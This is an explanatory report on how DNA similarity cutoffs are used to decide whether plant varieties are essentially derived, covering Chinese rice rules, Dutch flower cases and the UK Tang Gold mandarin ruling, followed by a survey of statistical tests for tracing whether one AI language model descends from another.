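The first company must submit proof of its right, evidence that the other rice is on the market, and a report from a qualified laboratory. If the companies cannot agree on a marker method, the authority chooses one. The ministry prefers methods that read many markers at once, so the laboratory will probably use MNPs.

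If the similarity is 91 per cent, the authority finds that the resistant rice is an EDV. The second company may object, but it must prove its case with evidence of how it bred the rice. If its records show an ordinary cross between parents that were 82 per cent alike, the authority should reverse its finding, because the offspring of such a cross are on average 91 per cent similar to each parent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91). If the records show five backcrosses to the protected rice, or if the company has no records, the finding stands. A single backcross is harder to classify, because the ministry's definition of derivation includes only "repeated" backcrossing.

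The second company might also argue that its rice has lost something essential, such as the protected variety's grain quality. It is unclear whether this would help, because the guidelines describe what the company must show in two different ways. One sentence requires it to show that its rice was not derived from the protected variety, which loss of quality does not prove. The next requires it to show that the rice is not an EDV, and loss of quality might help show that.

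If the similarity is 87 per cent, which is below both rice cutoffs, the authority finds that the rice is not an EDV. The guidelines give the first company no right to rebut this finding, although the second company has a right of rebuttal at 91 per cent. Yet a line backcrossed once to the protected rice would average 87 per cent if the other parent was 48 per cent similar to the protected rice. Even a line backcrossed twice could fall this low by chance if the other parent was very different.

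The first company could still try to prove that the rice has a single parent, although a mutant or gene-edited plant would be unlikely to differ at 13 per cent of markers. It could also obtain a second test using SSRs. If that showed 89 per cent similarity, the rice would be above the SSR cutoff but below the MNP one, and the authority would have to weigh breeding methods, selection and ancestry. Experts from a ministry panel may advise on such cases.

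Neither figure is precise enough for the procedure. With 150 markers, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points, so two rice varieties measured at 87 and 91 per cent might really be equally similar to the protected one. Unlike the heather test, the Chinese guidelines don't allow for this error, so in marginal cases, which company has to produce evidence may depend on which markers happened to be chosen.

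A finding of derivation does not determine how much the second company must pay. Wan Jianmin, who chairs China's national crop variety approval committee, told the press that neither the law nor industry standards fix a share, so the companies have to negotiate one. He cited a rice research group whose members had agreed to give the owner of the original variety at least 15 per cent of the profits from an EDV.

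### Foreign companies' concerns

According to FAS China, some international seed companies fear that the rules could disadvantage them in disputes with Chinese competitors. They object that the original right holder seems to bear the burden of proof, unlike in other countries, and that the rules emphasise standards developed in China.

China differs less from other countries than this suggests. ISF also starts with the burden of proof on the first breeder, and in China, as in the maize guidelines, the burden shifts at the cutoff. But the first breeder has to do more in China before the burden shifts. ISF would accept a strong resemblance between the plants as sufficient evidence, whereas the Chinese ministry expects a report from a qualified laboratory. In China, a case also normally ends if the similarity is just below the cutoff.

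The concern about standards is better founded. A foreign company may have years of marker data on its own varieties, but it must collect new data if the Chinese standards use different markers. It also needs a right granted in China, because protection elsewhere gives it no claim there. If the company is accused, it must defend itself with breeding records, and the guidelines don't provide for a neutral expert to inspect them, as lettuce arbitration allows. How foreign companies fare will depend largely on how county authorities handle confidential evidence and whether they treat foreign and Chinese records alike.

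### Keeping a cutoff up to date

A cutoff can become outdated when laboratories change their markers or breeders start crossing more closely related plants. ISF's guidelines for maize, lettuce, oilseed rape and ryegrass all provide for a review after five years.

In 2007, ISF's maize section planned to test any new marker protocol on the lines used to set the original cutoff, and to keep those lines in a gene bank. The later conversion from SSRs to SNPs preserved the existing level without testing whether it was still right. The stored lines cannot be used to test this, because they represent the breeding material of an earlier period. Experts would have to sample current varieties and recalculate the error rates.

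The Chinese ministry intends to adjust its cutoffs as breeding methods and standards improve, but it has not said how often and does not mention reference lines. It has also specified that a revised testing standard automatically replaces the old one. If a revision introduces different markers and the ministry keeps the same cutoff, some varieties will cross it even though the plants have not changed.

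Changing markers without changing the cutoff could have a large effect. SNP distances between maize lines are roughly half as large as SSR distances, so if the maize industry had kept its 82 per cent cutoff when it moved to SNPs, this would have been equivalent to an SSR cutoff of about 64 per cent. Unrelated maize lines are about 40 per cent alike by SSRs, so the offspring of an ordinary cross between them are on average 70 per cent like each parent. Most of those offspring would have been above the cutoff.

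### Breeding to stay under the number

Breeders who can afford DNA tests can also adapt to the cutoff by testing new lines and discarding those too similar to the initial variety. A breeder could keep only the lines below 91 per cent similarity from a family as varied as the 893 maize lines that Tian and colleagues bred. Breeders can select the same way after backcrossing, because some plants keep more of the donor's genome than others.

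There is little evidence on whether breeders do this. ISF claimed in 2003 that the EDV rule had already made breeders more careful in their breeding programmes, but it gave no figures, and most of its cutoffs did not yet exist. Wan has advised Chinese companies that modify existing varieties to change their strategies as soon as possible. Some may breed more original varieties, and others may make slightly larger modifications.

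If breeders were selecting lines to fall just under a similarity cutoff, unusually many new varieties should score slightly below it and few slightly above it, compared with varieties from before the cutoff. Researchers could look for this pattern with public markers, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The incentive to select in this way depends on how far a result below the cutoff protects the breeder from a claim. Under ISF's rules, a maize breeder whose line is 90.5 per cent similar to a protected one avoids the presumption of derivation, but the protected line's breeder can still bring a claim based on the plants' appearance or on breeding records. In China, a rice breeder whose variety has an MNP similarity of 89.5 per cent can normally expect a finding that it is not an EDV, so the incentive is stronger.

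## How courts have treated the numbers

In the 2026 mandarin case, the High Court noted that courts worldwide had considered whether a variety is essentially derived only a handful of times, and never before in the UK. Three of the earlier rulings were Dutch cases about cut flowers. The claimants won two of them with the help of DNA evidence. In the third, an appeal court distrusted the DNA markers and decided the case on the plants' appearance. Neither side in the mandarin case needed a similarity figure, because they agreed on how the new mandarin had come about.

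### A freesia that matched at every marker

*Essentially Derived Varieties* (Overdijk, 2013), written by a Dutch lawyer for UPOV's 2013 seminar, reviews the three Dutch rulings. The simplest, from 2008, concerned two freesias, the protected Ricastor and a newer variety, Mercurius, which Hofland was selling. AFLP markers showed no difference between them. They also matched in 38 of 39 recorded characteristics, differing only in that Mercurius had a slightly rougher stem. Their flowers differed in size too, but flower size was not one of the recorded characteristics. A judge in preliminary proceedings found infringement and ordered Hofland to stop marketing Mercurius.

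Mercurius had no measurable genetic difference from Ricastor, so it would have exceeded any similarity cutoff and the judge did not have to choose one. The claimant might have won without the EDV rule, because the 1991 Act also extends a breeder's right to varieties that are not clearly distinguishable from the protected one. Mercurius was an EDV if its rougher stem was enough to make it distinct, and if not, selling it infringed the right in Ricastor anyway. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on pairs of varieties that differ at some markers.

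### Two rivals of one gypsophila

Danziger, a flower breeder, owned the right in Dangypmini, a gypsophila that it sold as Million Stars. Gypsophilas bear clouds of small white flowers, which florists use to fill out bouquets. Danziger claimed that two rival varieties were derived from Dangypmini: Bambino, from Biological Industries, and Blancanieves, from Astée Flowers. In both disputes, each side had its own AFLP comparison, and the results conflicted. Overdijk gives these details:

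| | Bambino | Blancanieves |
|---|---|---|
| Danziger's AFLP result | Jaccard 0.91 | Jaccard 0.944 and 0.937 |
| The rival's AFLP result | More than 13% difference | Jaccard 0.822 |
| How the rival variety arose, according to Danziger | Possibly by radiation | By chromosome doubling |
| Visible differences, according to the rival | At least 9 characteristics | 17 of 21 characteristics |
| Ruling | Infringement (preliminary, 2007) | Not an EDV (appeal, 2009) |

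A judge at the District Court of The Hague ruled on the gypsophila variety Bambino on 7 September 2007. IE-Forum's *Danziger Dan Flower Farm vs. Biological Industries Plant Propagation Ltd. c.s* (2007), a short summary on a Dutch legal website, attributes the finding of infringement partly to genetic similarity: excluding mutants, Bambino and Million Stars resembled each other far more than other gypsophilas did. The judge in effect applied the tail principle by asking whether this pair stood out among gypsophilas in general, but set no percentile.

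The judge also had an expert's opinion that radiation could change about 3.5 per cent of a plant's markers, or 8 out of 228. This may be compatible with a Jaccard similarity of 0.91, although 0.91 seems to imply more change, because Jaccard ignores bands that neither plant has. If only 89 of the 228 bands appeared in at least one of the plants, 8 differences would produce a similarity of 0.91.

The judge then referred to cutoffs below 0.90 for other crops. Overdijk lists these as Jaccard values of 0.82 for cotton and 0.875 for maize. The seed industry's figures are 0.875 for cotton and 0.82 for maize, and neither is a Jaccard similarity. The mistake may be the judge's or Overdijk's. Even the correct figures would have been of little use, because cutoffs for maize and cotton don't show how similar independent gypsophilas normally are. The comparison with other gypsophilas was much better evidence.

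The ruling also rested on grounds unrelated to DNA. The judge did not believe Biological Industries' claim that it had never used Danziger's variety. The judge also dismissed the visible differences as irrelevant or insignificant because they were not part of the protocol for testing distinctness. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with UPOV's 2023 notes, under which a characteristic can be essential whether or not examiners use it.

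Biological Industries produced its own AFLP result only later, so the judge apparently had just one figure to consider. Overdijk dates the dispute to 2007–2010 but reports no later ruling. A preliminary ruling does not bind the court that decides the merits, so the Bambino decision is weak authority for treating 0.91, or any other value, as proof of derivation.

### Why the appeal court distrusted the markers

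The Blancanieves dispute began in 2002, and the Court of Appeal in The Hague gave the final ruling on 29 December 2009. The court had AFLP results from both sides. Danziger's two tests agreed closely, showing that the plants differed in about 6 per cent of the bands found in either plant. In Astée's results, they differed in nearly 18 per cent.

A cutoff would not have resolved this conflict. According to Overdijk, CIOPORA wanted the burden of proof to shift at a Jaccard similarity of 0.90 for all ornamental crops. Under that rule, Astée would have had to prove that its variety was not essentially derived if the court used Danziger's figures, but not if it used Astée's. If the rule had used Dice similarity instead, even Astée's own test would have put its variety right at the cutoff.

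The court called the use of AFLP markers "open to objections". It held that a reliable comparison requires markers with several alleles and a representative sample of the whole genome, and it considered 230 to 260 markers too few. If each test used about that many, the chance selection of markers would seldom make their results differ by more than about eight points. Most other possible causes of a difference are practical, such as different plant samples, incomplete cutting of the DNA or different readings of faint bands. A third test by a neutral laboratory, using an agreed protocol, might have shown which side's result was more accurate.

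These objections would affect some of the industry's cutoffs more than others. A Dutch court could raise the same doubts about the lettuce cutoff, which is also based on AFLPs. The 3,072 maize SNPs should meet the demand for a representative sample, but the demand for markers with several alleles would exclude them if taken literally. China's MNP markers fit the court's description better, since each can have many alleles.

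### The Dutch limit of "one or very few" differences

After setting the markers aside, the appeal court compared the plants themselves. It held that an EDV can differ from the initial variety in only one or a few inheritable characteristics. Overdijk traces this limit to a document in which UPOV inferred it from the Act's examples of derivation. The official test of Blancanieves had found 17 differences from Dangypmini. Nine of them concerned plant structure and flower form, which the court considered important to growing and using a cut flower. Because nine was more than a few, the court held that Blancanieves was not an EDV.

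Biological Industries had also claimed at least nine differences from the same initial variety, but lost. The courts in the gypsophila cases therefore disagreed more about which differences count than about how many are allowed. In 2007, the judge excluded characteristics outside the testing protocol, while in 2009 the court gave most weight to characteristics that affected the plant's value. The later approach is closer to UPOV's current definition of essential characteristics.

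Danziger argued that chromosome doubling caused all the differences in Blancanieves. If so, a single treatment changed 17 characteristics, and the court, by counting each one separately, made a simple act of derivation look like extensive breeding. For this reason, Krieger and colleagues object to counting differences. But Danziger's theory does not fully fit its own DNA evidence. Doubling adds copies of DNA the plant already has, and AFLPs do not detect extra copies, so in principle doubling should change very few bands. Some of the 6 per cent difference would then need another explanation, whether laboratory error, further mutations or a second parent.

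Overdijk concluded in 2013 that Dutch courts generally treated a variety as an EDV only if it had one or very few differences from the initial variety, both in its genes and in its appearance. He contrasted this with CIOPORA's position that the rule should cover any variety that showed only insignificant changes and was meant to circumvent the original right. That could include varieties from ordinary crosses, and he questioned whether that was desirable. He also thought breeders needed to know whether a variety could be "derived" if nobody had physically used the initial one.

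UPOV adopted the phrase "one or very few" in its 2017 notes but dropped it in 2023, so a Dutch court hearing the Blancanieves case today would have less support for a numerical limit on differences. Danziger would still have to prove that Blancanieves came from Dangypmini alone. If it did, UPOV would regard Blancanieves as predominantly derived, and the court would have to decide whether Blancanieves had retained Dangypmini's essential characteristics. DNA evidence would be more important than in 2009, because the court would use it to establish parentage.

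### An irradiated mandarin

In the mandarin case, nobody disputed parentage. In the early 1980s, a researcher in Morocco, El Bachir Nadori, identified a promising tree among mandarin seedlings. Farmers tried it but removed their trees in 1985 because the fruit had too many seeds. That year, Nadori sent budwood to the University of California, Riverside. He later discovered that the trees bear seedless fruit if insects cannot bring them pollen from other varieties, and the mandarin became a commercial success under the name Nadorcott. Meanwhile, the university irradiated material grown from his budwood to make the plants sterile. The result was Tang Gold, which is seedless even when other mandarins grow nearby.

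Nador Cott Protection (NCP), which owns the right in Nadorcott, sued Asda for selling Tang Gold. The parties told the High Court that the varieties were alike, including in fruit size and ease of peeling, except for two differences caused by the radiation. Nadorcott has fertile pollen, which can cause seeds in other mandarins, while Tang Gold has almost none. Nadorcott also forms seeds in its own fruit when pollinated by a compatible variety, while Tang Gold stays essentially seedless even when pollinated by hand.

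Tang Gold therefore had one parent and was clearly distinguishable from it, and Asda contested neither point. A DNA test would presumably have shown a similarity close to 1, but it would have added nothing. The remaining question was whether Tang Gold had retained Nadorcott's essential characteristics.

NCP wanted the court to disregard every difference that resulted from derivation. One of the Californian researchers had compared Tang Gold to last year's car with better fuel economy, and NCP cited this as evidence that the two mandarins were basically the same. Asda replied that in most mutants, all the genetic differences result from derivation. If those never counted, it argued, every predominantly derived variety would be an EDV, and the references to essential characteristics would have no purpose.

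Mellor gave "retaining" its ordinary meaning and rejected NCP's attempts to play it down. He then asked which characteristics were essential to Nadorcott in particular, rather than to mandarins in general. He reasoned that shoppers want fruit with few or no seeds, and that this preference reaches growers through the supply chain. Nadorcott growers must cover the trees with nets to produce such fruit, or plant them far from other citrus varieties. An expert for Asda cited a recommended distance of two or three kilometres. Tang Gold growers need neither precaution. Mellor concluded that seediness and fertile pollen were both essential characteristics of Nadorcott and that Tang Gold had retained neither, so it was not an EDV.

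HGF's *Agritech Thymes* (2026), a commentary by patent attorneys, emphasises that the court considered how growers cultivate the fruit as well as the fruit itself. This mattered because the mandarins are practically the same in the shops. Commercial growers of Nadorcott prevent cross-pollination, so both varieties are sold seedless.

The trial lasted two days, and neither side cross-examined the other's expert. NCP had not specified which characteristics it considered essential, or responded in its written case to Asda's claim that seediness and pollen fertility were essential. Mellor said that NCP's barrister could not argue the point about seediness with any real conviction. A claimant that prepared this part of the case more fully might do better, for example by arguing that seediness is not fundamental to the variety's value because growers pay to suppress it.

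### Losing a characteristic or gaining one

Mellor reconciled "retain" and "conform" by distinguishing losses from additions. In his view, an EDV must keep the initial variety's essential characteristics, but derivation may give it new ones. Asda had proposed much the same distinction. The spotted-leaf apple is an EDV by this test because it keeps everything valuable in the original and adds a spot. A maize line with an inserted gene for herbicide tolerance is also an EDV. A red mutant of a pink rose is independent because it has lost the pink.

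Many changes can be described as either a loss or a gain. The radiation took away Nadorcott's fertility, but one could equally say that it gave Tang Gold reliable seedlessness, which is the quality growers pay for. On the second description, Tang Gold would still meet the definition of an EDV. Similarly, the barley mutant that resists mildew has either gained resistance or lost susceptibility. Susceptibility affects growers much as seediness does, since they must spray the crop or accept losses. A breeder accused of derivation could therefore use Mellor's reasoning to argue that susceptibility was an essential characteristic that the mutant had not retained.

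In practice, the distinction may favour breeders who induce mutations over those who insert genes. Mutations more often disable a gene than create a new function, so the developer of a useful mutant can often point to something the plant has lost. Yet one of the main complaints that led to the EDV rule was about mutants.

Mellor's use of UPOV's notes is also open to question. He relied on them to define essential characteristics but found them unhelpful in deciding how far protection should extend. The notes support both sides on that point, as Spain's objection had shown. But English courts give priority to the words of the statute, and in the 1997 Act Parliament copied both requirements almost exactly from the convention.

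In *'Tang Gold' is not essentially derived from 'Nadorcott' plant variety* (2026), Bosse, a specialist in plant variety rights, argues that because these rights are so rarely litigated, breeders and other interested parties have largely decided for themselves what the law means. Bosse adds that their assumptions may turn out to have no basis in the text of the law when a judge finally examines them. Kluwer Patents Blog's *Too Seedless to Infringe?* is more restrained and takes the ruling as a sign that predominant derivation alone may not be enough to make a variety essentially derived. It also says the rule can still cover other mutants.

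### The same mandarins in other countries

Under the EU's definition, which has no retention requirement, Tang Gold would probably be an EDV. Mellor found that Tang Gold conforms if one ignores the effects of the radiation, and acknowledged that the EU wording might lead to a different result. NCP's British right was an EU right until 1 January 2021, when it became a separate national right after Brexit, so NCP may have lost the case because the statute changed.

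Nobody knows how a court in the EU would decide, although NCP has been seeking a ruling since 2008. According to the parties' agreed chronology for the High Court, NCP sued a Spanish research institute and Eurosemillas, the company that licenses Tang Gold, in Valencia. The court refused to stop them while the case was pending. Spain's agriculture minister then disputed the court's power to decide whether a variety is an EDV, and the Supreme Court confirmed that power only in December 2011. Eurosemillas later challenged the validity of the right in Nadorcott, and NCP won that dispute in March 2025. When Mellor heard the English case in November 2025, the Spanish court had still not set a trial date.

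In South Africa, NCP sued in 2014. The court decided to consider first whether NCP's right was valid, and the parties were still exchanging documents in 2025. In the two seasons before the claim, a citrus organisation there had supplied nurseries with almost 540,000 Tang Gold buds for grafting. NCP's local licensee found tens of thousands of young Tang Gold trees at one nursery under the generic label "mandarin".

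These delays affected the second issue in the English case. British law lets a right holder act against imported fruit unless it has had a reasonable opportunity to exercise its rights against the unauthorised use of the plants. Asda argued that NCP had that opportunity in Spain and South Africa. Mellor disagreed, holding that only the British right was relevant and that, in any event, unfinished lawsuits had not prevented any harvests. If Tang Gold had been an EDV, NCP could have stopped imports from both countries, but not from Peru, Chile or Egypt, where it has no right in Nadorcott.

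The English ruling may not be final. In *Sowing the Seeds*, Edwards, Conlan and colleagues report that NCP got permission to appeal on 15 April 2026 and that Asda's separate challenge to the validity of the British right is pending. They also suggest waiting to see whether courts in countries with more plant breeders prefer a broader rule.

### DNA tests of identity

Courts rely on DNA more readily when the question is whether two plants belong to the same variety. FreshPlaza's *Chinese Supreme Court rules on PremA280 apple patent infringement* describes a five-year dispute over a New Zealand apple, largely from the point of view of the company that enforces the right in China. The defendants sold the fruit as Longwei and claimed prior rights to it. China's agriculture ministry ran SSR tests and found Longwei genetically identical to the protected apple, and the Supreme People's Court ruled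 against the defendants. The court reasoned that two breeders were unlikely to produce identical apples independently, and found that the plant material came from an unauthorised disclosure.

A court in Bari, Italy, reached a similar result in October 2025. According to the rights holder, Sun World, in FreshPlaza's *Legal production for green seedless grape variety secured*, investigators used a drone to locate a grower's vines, and SSR markers then confirmed that they belonged to a protected variety. The court accepted the genetic evidence as reliable and ordered the vines removed before a final ruling.

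These cases are easier because plants of one variety should match at practically every marker, so the court doesn't have to decide how much similarity is too much or which breeding method produced it. But even if a few dozen SSR markers all match, the plant may be a mutant of the variety rather than the variety itself. The difference hardly matters if the protected variety's owner has a claim either way, but it could decide the case in a country that has no EDV rule for the crop.

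### Has a similarity figure ever decided a case?

None of the four EDV rulings rested on a similarity figure alone. The Bambino decision comes closest, because the judge discounted the visible differences and gave weight to the genetic resemblance. But the judge also disbelieved the defendant's account of how it had bred the plant. In the freesia case, the two varieties matched completely at the AFLP markers, but they also looked almost identical. The Blancanieves court found the markers unreliable, and in the mandarin case a similarity figure would have been irrelevant.

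These four disputes are limited evidence of how courts would treat cutoffs, because all of them concerned flowers or fruit, and none concerned a crop for which ISF had agreed a cutoff and a testing protocol. A judge in a maize case would have public markers and published error rates instead of the improvised comparisons in the Bambino case. The Chinese guidelines may produce a clearer test, because a county authority can find that a rice variety is an EDV based on its similarity figure if the accused company offers no defence. A court reviewing such a finding would have to decide whether the figure is enough.

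Even where a cutoff shifts the burden of proof, a judge may not need to rely on the shift. In discussing the import question, Mellor observed that courts decide a case on the burden of proof only when the evidence does not settle it. If breeding records, witnesses and field comparisons are available, they will usually matter more than which side bears the burden. In such cases, the cutoff mainly serves to make the accused breeder produce the breeding records.

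### Disputes that end without a ruling

The published rulings are not a representative sample of disputes. If two maize lines are 98 per cent similar and the second breeder has no innocent explanation, that breeder will probably pay for a licence, while at 80 per cent the first breeder will probably not sue. Cases tend to reach judgment when each side thinks it can win, or when so much money is at stake that neither will give way. Cutoffs could therefore be settling many disputes that never appear in the case law. They could also lead breeders with a good defence to pay because a trial would cost more.

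Parties to arbitration usually keep awards confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from the absence of published awards whether ISF's members follow the cutoffs, negotiate around them or ignore them.

In January 2024, NCP took another supermarket chain, Sainsbury's, to court over the Tang Gold mandarin. Fruitnet's *UK judge's decision to dismiss Nador Cott Protection's case* reports that NCP said later that year that Sainsbury's had agreed to stop selling the fruit until other proceedings were over. At that time, according to Asda's lawyers, Appleyard Lees, no court in any country had decided whether Tang Gold was an EDV. Under Mellor's later ruling, Sainsbury's had been free to sell it.

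## Measuring whether one AI model comes from another

Both sides in the mandarin case agreed on the new variety's parent, but AI models often have no reliable record of theirs. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and developers can leave the base-model field blank or fill it in wrongly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models had no documented parent. A lineage test looks for evidence of parentage in the models themselves.

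### Weights, activations and outputs

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has several matrices (large tables of weights) that turn the numbers coming in into new numbers, called activations. Each activation comes from one hidden unit, which has its own row of weights. From the last layer's activations, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can compare two models at any of these points:

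| What the test compares | Typical statistic | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cosine similarity | Both sets of weights |
| Activations | Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Both sets of weights, and hardware to run the models |
| Outputs | Share of prompts that produce the same next token | Permission to send prompts to the models |

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights, x and y, is

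Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

It is 1 if the lists are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Developers normally set a new model's weights at random before training. If two developers do this independently, the products xᵢyᵢ are negative about as often as positive and almost cancel out. For N weights, the result is typically within about 1/√N of zero, which is 0.0014 for half a million weights.

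Bin Adil and Aamir sample about that many weights from each type of matrix. A compressed copy of the open model Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Almost any cutoff between those values would separate the two cases. Varieties of one crop share ancestors, so plant breeders have no such gap. Even unrelated maize lines are about 40 per cent alike by SSRs.

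Training does not make two separately started models look related, even when they learn from the same text. The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so a unit that performs a certain function in one model will generally have a different number in the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested this by training two models of the same design on the same dataset, with different random starts and data order. They compared the models at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a relationship. That is less than 1 per cent of the tokens used to train Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but their main experiment included fully trained models and gave the same result.

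Convergent breeding can make unrelated plants look related. The equivalent problem in AI has little effect on a direct comparison of weights, but it does affect comparisons of outputs, since two models that learned from similar text may give similar answers.

### A similarity score and a p-value

A similarity score measures how alike two models are. Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that two models had independent random starts. Their p-value is the probability that two such models would match at least as closely as the pair observed. A very small p-value means that models with independent starts would almost never match so well.

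One version of their test measures the distance between the two models' weights, then randomly renumbers the hidden units of one model and measures again. If the models are independent, the original numbering was as arbitrary as any other and should match no better than the shuffled ones. If one model came from the other, units with the same number still correspond, so the original numbering matches best. With T shuffled copies, the p-value is

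(1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units have the same index numbers. Zhu and colleagues do this in each layer and combine the results, which can produce far smaller p-values.

The 21 models tested share the design of Llama's 7-billion-weight version and form 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs, the models had a common origin, and the faster tests gave all 69 extremely small p-values, many too small for the software to represent. For the 141 independent pairs, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those reported for Llama 2 and four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.98. The tests detected the connection between Llama 2 and Llemma even though Llemma's developers had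 trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training.

The distance between two models' weights can be a reliable basis for a p-value even if it is unreliable as a score. Earlier researchers had found that the raw distance was sometimes larger between related models than between unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues calculated p-values from that distance, every related pair got the lowest possible value. They suggest that the shuffling puts the distances on a common scale.

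A p-value also lets an examiner choose the rate of false matches in advance, without collecting a reference set of models. Comparing every pair among 2.9 million models would take about 4.2 trillion tests. If all the models were independent, a cutoff of 0.01 would produce about 42 billion false matches, while a cutoff of 10⁻²⁰ would probably produce none. The related pairs in the study would still fall far below the stricter cutoff. These error rates hold only if the test's assumptions about random starts and ordinary training are correct.

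*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) later found traces of the random starting weights in trained models. Comparing models with their own starting weights after about 10 billion tokens of training gave p-values below 0.01, while the p-values for models from different random starts stayed above 0.01. This margin is much narrower than in Zhu and colleagues' study, and an authority that used 0.01 as a cutoff would, on average, falsely match about one in every hundred independent pairs.

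### How activation scores can mislead

To compare activations, researchers give both models the same inputs. For each model, they make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity of the two tables after centring. It works even if the models have different numbers of hidden units, because each table's size depends only on the number of inputs.

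*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) calculated CKA for 34 models, using 200 queries and a single layer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.816 against its own Instruct version, which Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. That score looks high, but interpreting it requires knowing how unrelated models score.

According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), CKA between unrelated models can reach 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 hidden units. Pure noise would produce the same value, since CKA for random activations is approximately d / (d + n) for d units and n inputs, and 8,192 / 8,392 is 0.976. With so many units, each input resembles itself and hardly resembles any other, so both models' tables of similarities between inputs have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, even if the models share no ancestry. A corrected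 version of CKA leaves out the diagonals. Real activations are not noise, so the error for them will differ, but a cutoff for uncorrected CKA means little unless it specifies the number of inputs and units.

The choice of inputs also affects the results. *SELF* (2025) tested REEF, an earlier method that uses CKA, on models unrelated to Llama 2. REEF's scores depended heavily on the dataset, and some datasets produced severe false positives. *SELF* promotes a rival method based on weights, but the later work on CKA supports its criticism. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead changes one word of a prompt and records the change in the model's attention, which is how much weight each word gets when the model processes the others. Models grouped by lineage in its plots, but the plots do not give a false positive rate.

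These problems come from the score, not from the use of activations. One version of Zhu and colleagues' test uses activations and still gives valid p-values, because it too checks whether units with the same number correspond.

### Testing a model through its outputs

If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders cannot inspect its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation, and record how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors, and name the possible parent as the source only if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

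Controls are necessary because no fixed match rate indicates descent. The most similar pair of base models in one of their collections agreed on 64 per cent of prompts. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared models' next-token probabilities. By that measure, Llama 2 was further from its descendant CodeLlama than from two models with independent random starts, Meta's original Llama and another developer's Amber.

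Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in one collection with 1 to 4 billion weights each and another of smaller and more varied models. Precision is the share of the test's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of true descendants that it finds:

| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision / recall | Smaller models: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
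| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, they put precision at 90 to 95 per cent and recall at 80 to 90 per cent. More prompts find more descendants but also produce more false accusations, because they test a different hypothesis from Zhu and colleagues. A small p-value in their test means that the suspect resembles the possible parent more than it resembles the controls, which may be because the two models learned from similar text. With match rates near 50 per cent and a single control, the result is significant with 500 prompts if the suspect matches the possible parent about five percentage points more often than it matches the control. With 3,000 prompts, about two points are enough. The extra prompts make small, real resemblances significant, including those unrelated to descent, so a significance level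 of 5 per cent doesn't limit false accusations to 5 per cent.

The result also depends on the controls, much as a percentile cutoff for barley depends on the reference set. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, some of which specialised in fields such as medicine or coding. Two coding models resemble each other more than either resembles a general model, so general models make poor controls for them. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching for the most likely one.

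Better statistics would not raise recall to 100 per cent, because some descendants behave more like another model than like their parent. Even with 3,000 prompts, the true parent was the closest match for only 93 per cent of descendants in one collection and 89 per cent in the other.

### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Fine-tuned models are the easiest to trace by their weights. Two independent researchers, Bin Adil and Aamir, built a program that combines four comparisons of weights into an estimated probability that one model descends from another. They tested it on 13 derived models whose developers had documented their parentage, and on 107 pairings of unrelated models. It identified the right parent for all 13. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pairing was 0.66, so a cutoff of 0.90 produced no false positives.

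The test covered only 107 pairings. Even if these were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 3 per cent. The same models appear in many pairings, so the uncertainty is greater. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to artificial models, and they trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact values. They also excluded from the score a model made by extending its parent from 32 layers to 48. The program found no match for it because it cannot line up models with different numbers of layers.

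Zhu and colleagues also have a test for models of different designs. It does not guarantee exact p-values, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta made by cutting down the larger model. It can therefore show that part of a model came from another model when the rest did not.

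A merged model's weights can reveal each parent's share as well as its identity. If two parents have weights of 0.20 and 0.30 at some position and the merged model has 0.23, the first contributed 70 per cent and the second 30. In practice the figures are noisy, so Bin Adil and Aamir find the shares, adding up to 1, that best fit about half a million weights. The parents usually descend from the same base model and are almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. The calculation therefore uses the small differences between them, which point in different directions when the parents were trained separately.

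They tried this on Monarch-7B, whose developer had published the recipe:

| Parent | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.291 |

A plant breeder would need the other parent to estimate a share this directly. But the method works only if the examiner has the right list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model and supplied its grandparents, the calculation attributed a 44 per cent share to one grandparent. That share reflected older ancestry rather than how the developer had made the model. Even with the right list, the program classed Monarch-7B as ambiguous rather than as a merger, because two of its parents had changed from their base in almost the same way and the merging method had added noise.

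Tests of weights can miss a distilled model, because a developer may train it from new random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent of the one it learned from, so a large p-value would be correct by their definition. If the developer starts from some of the original's weights, a weight test may still detect the connection.

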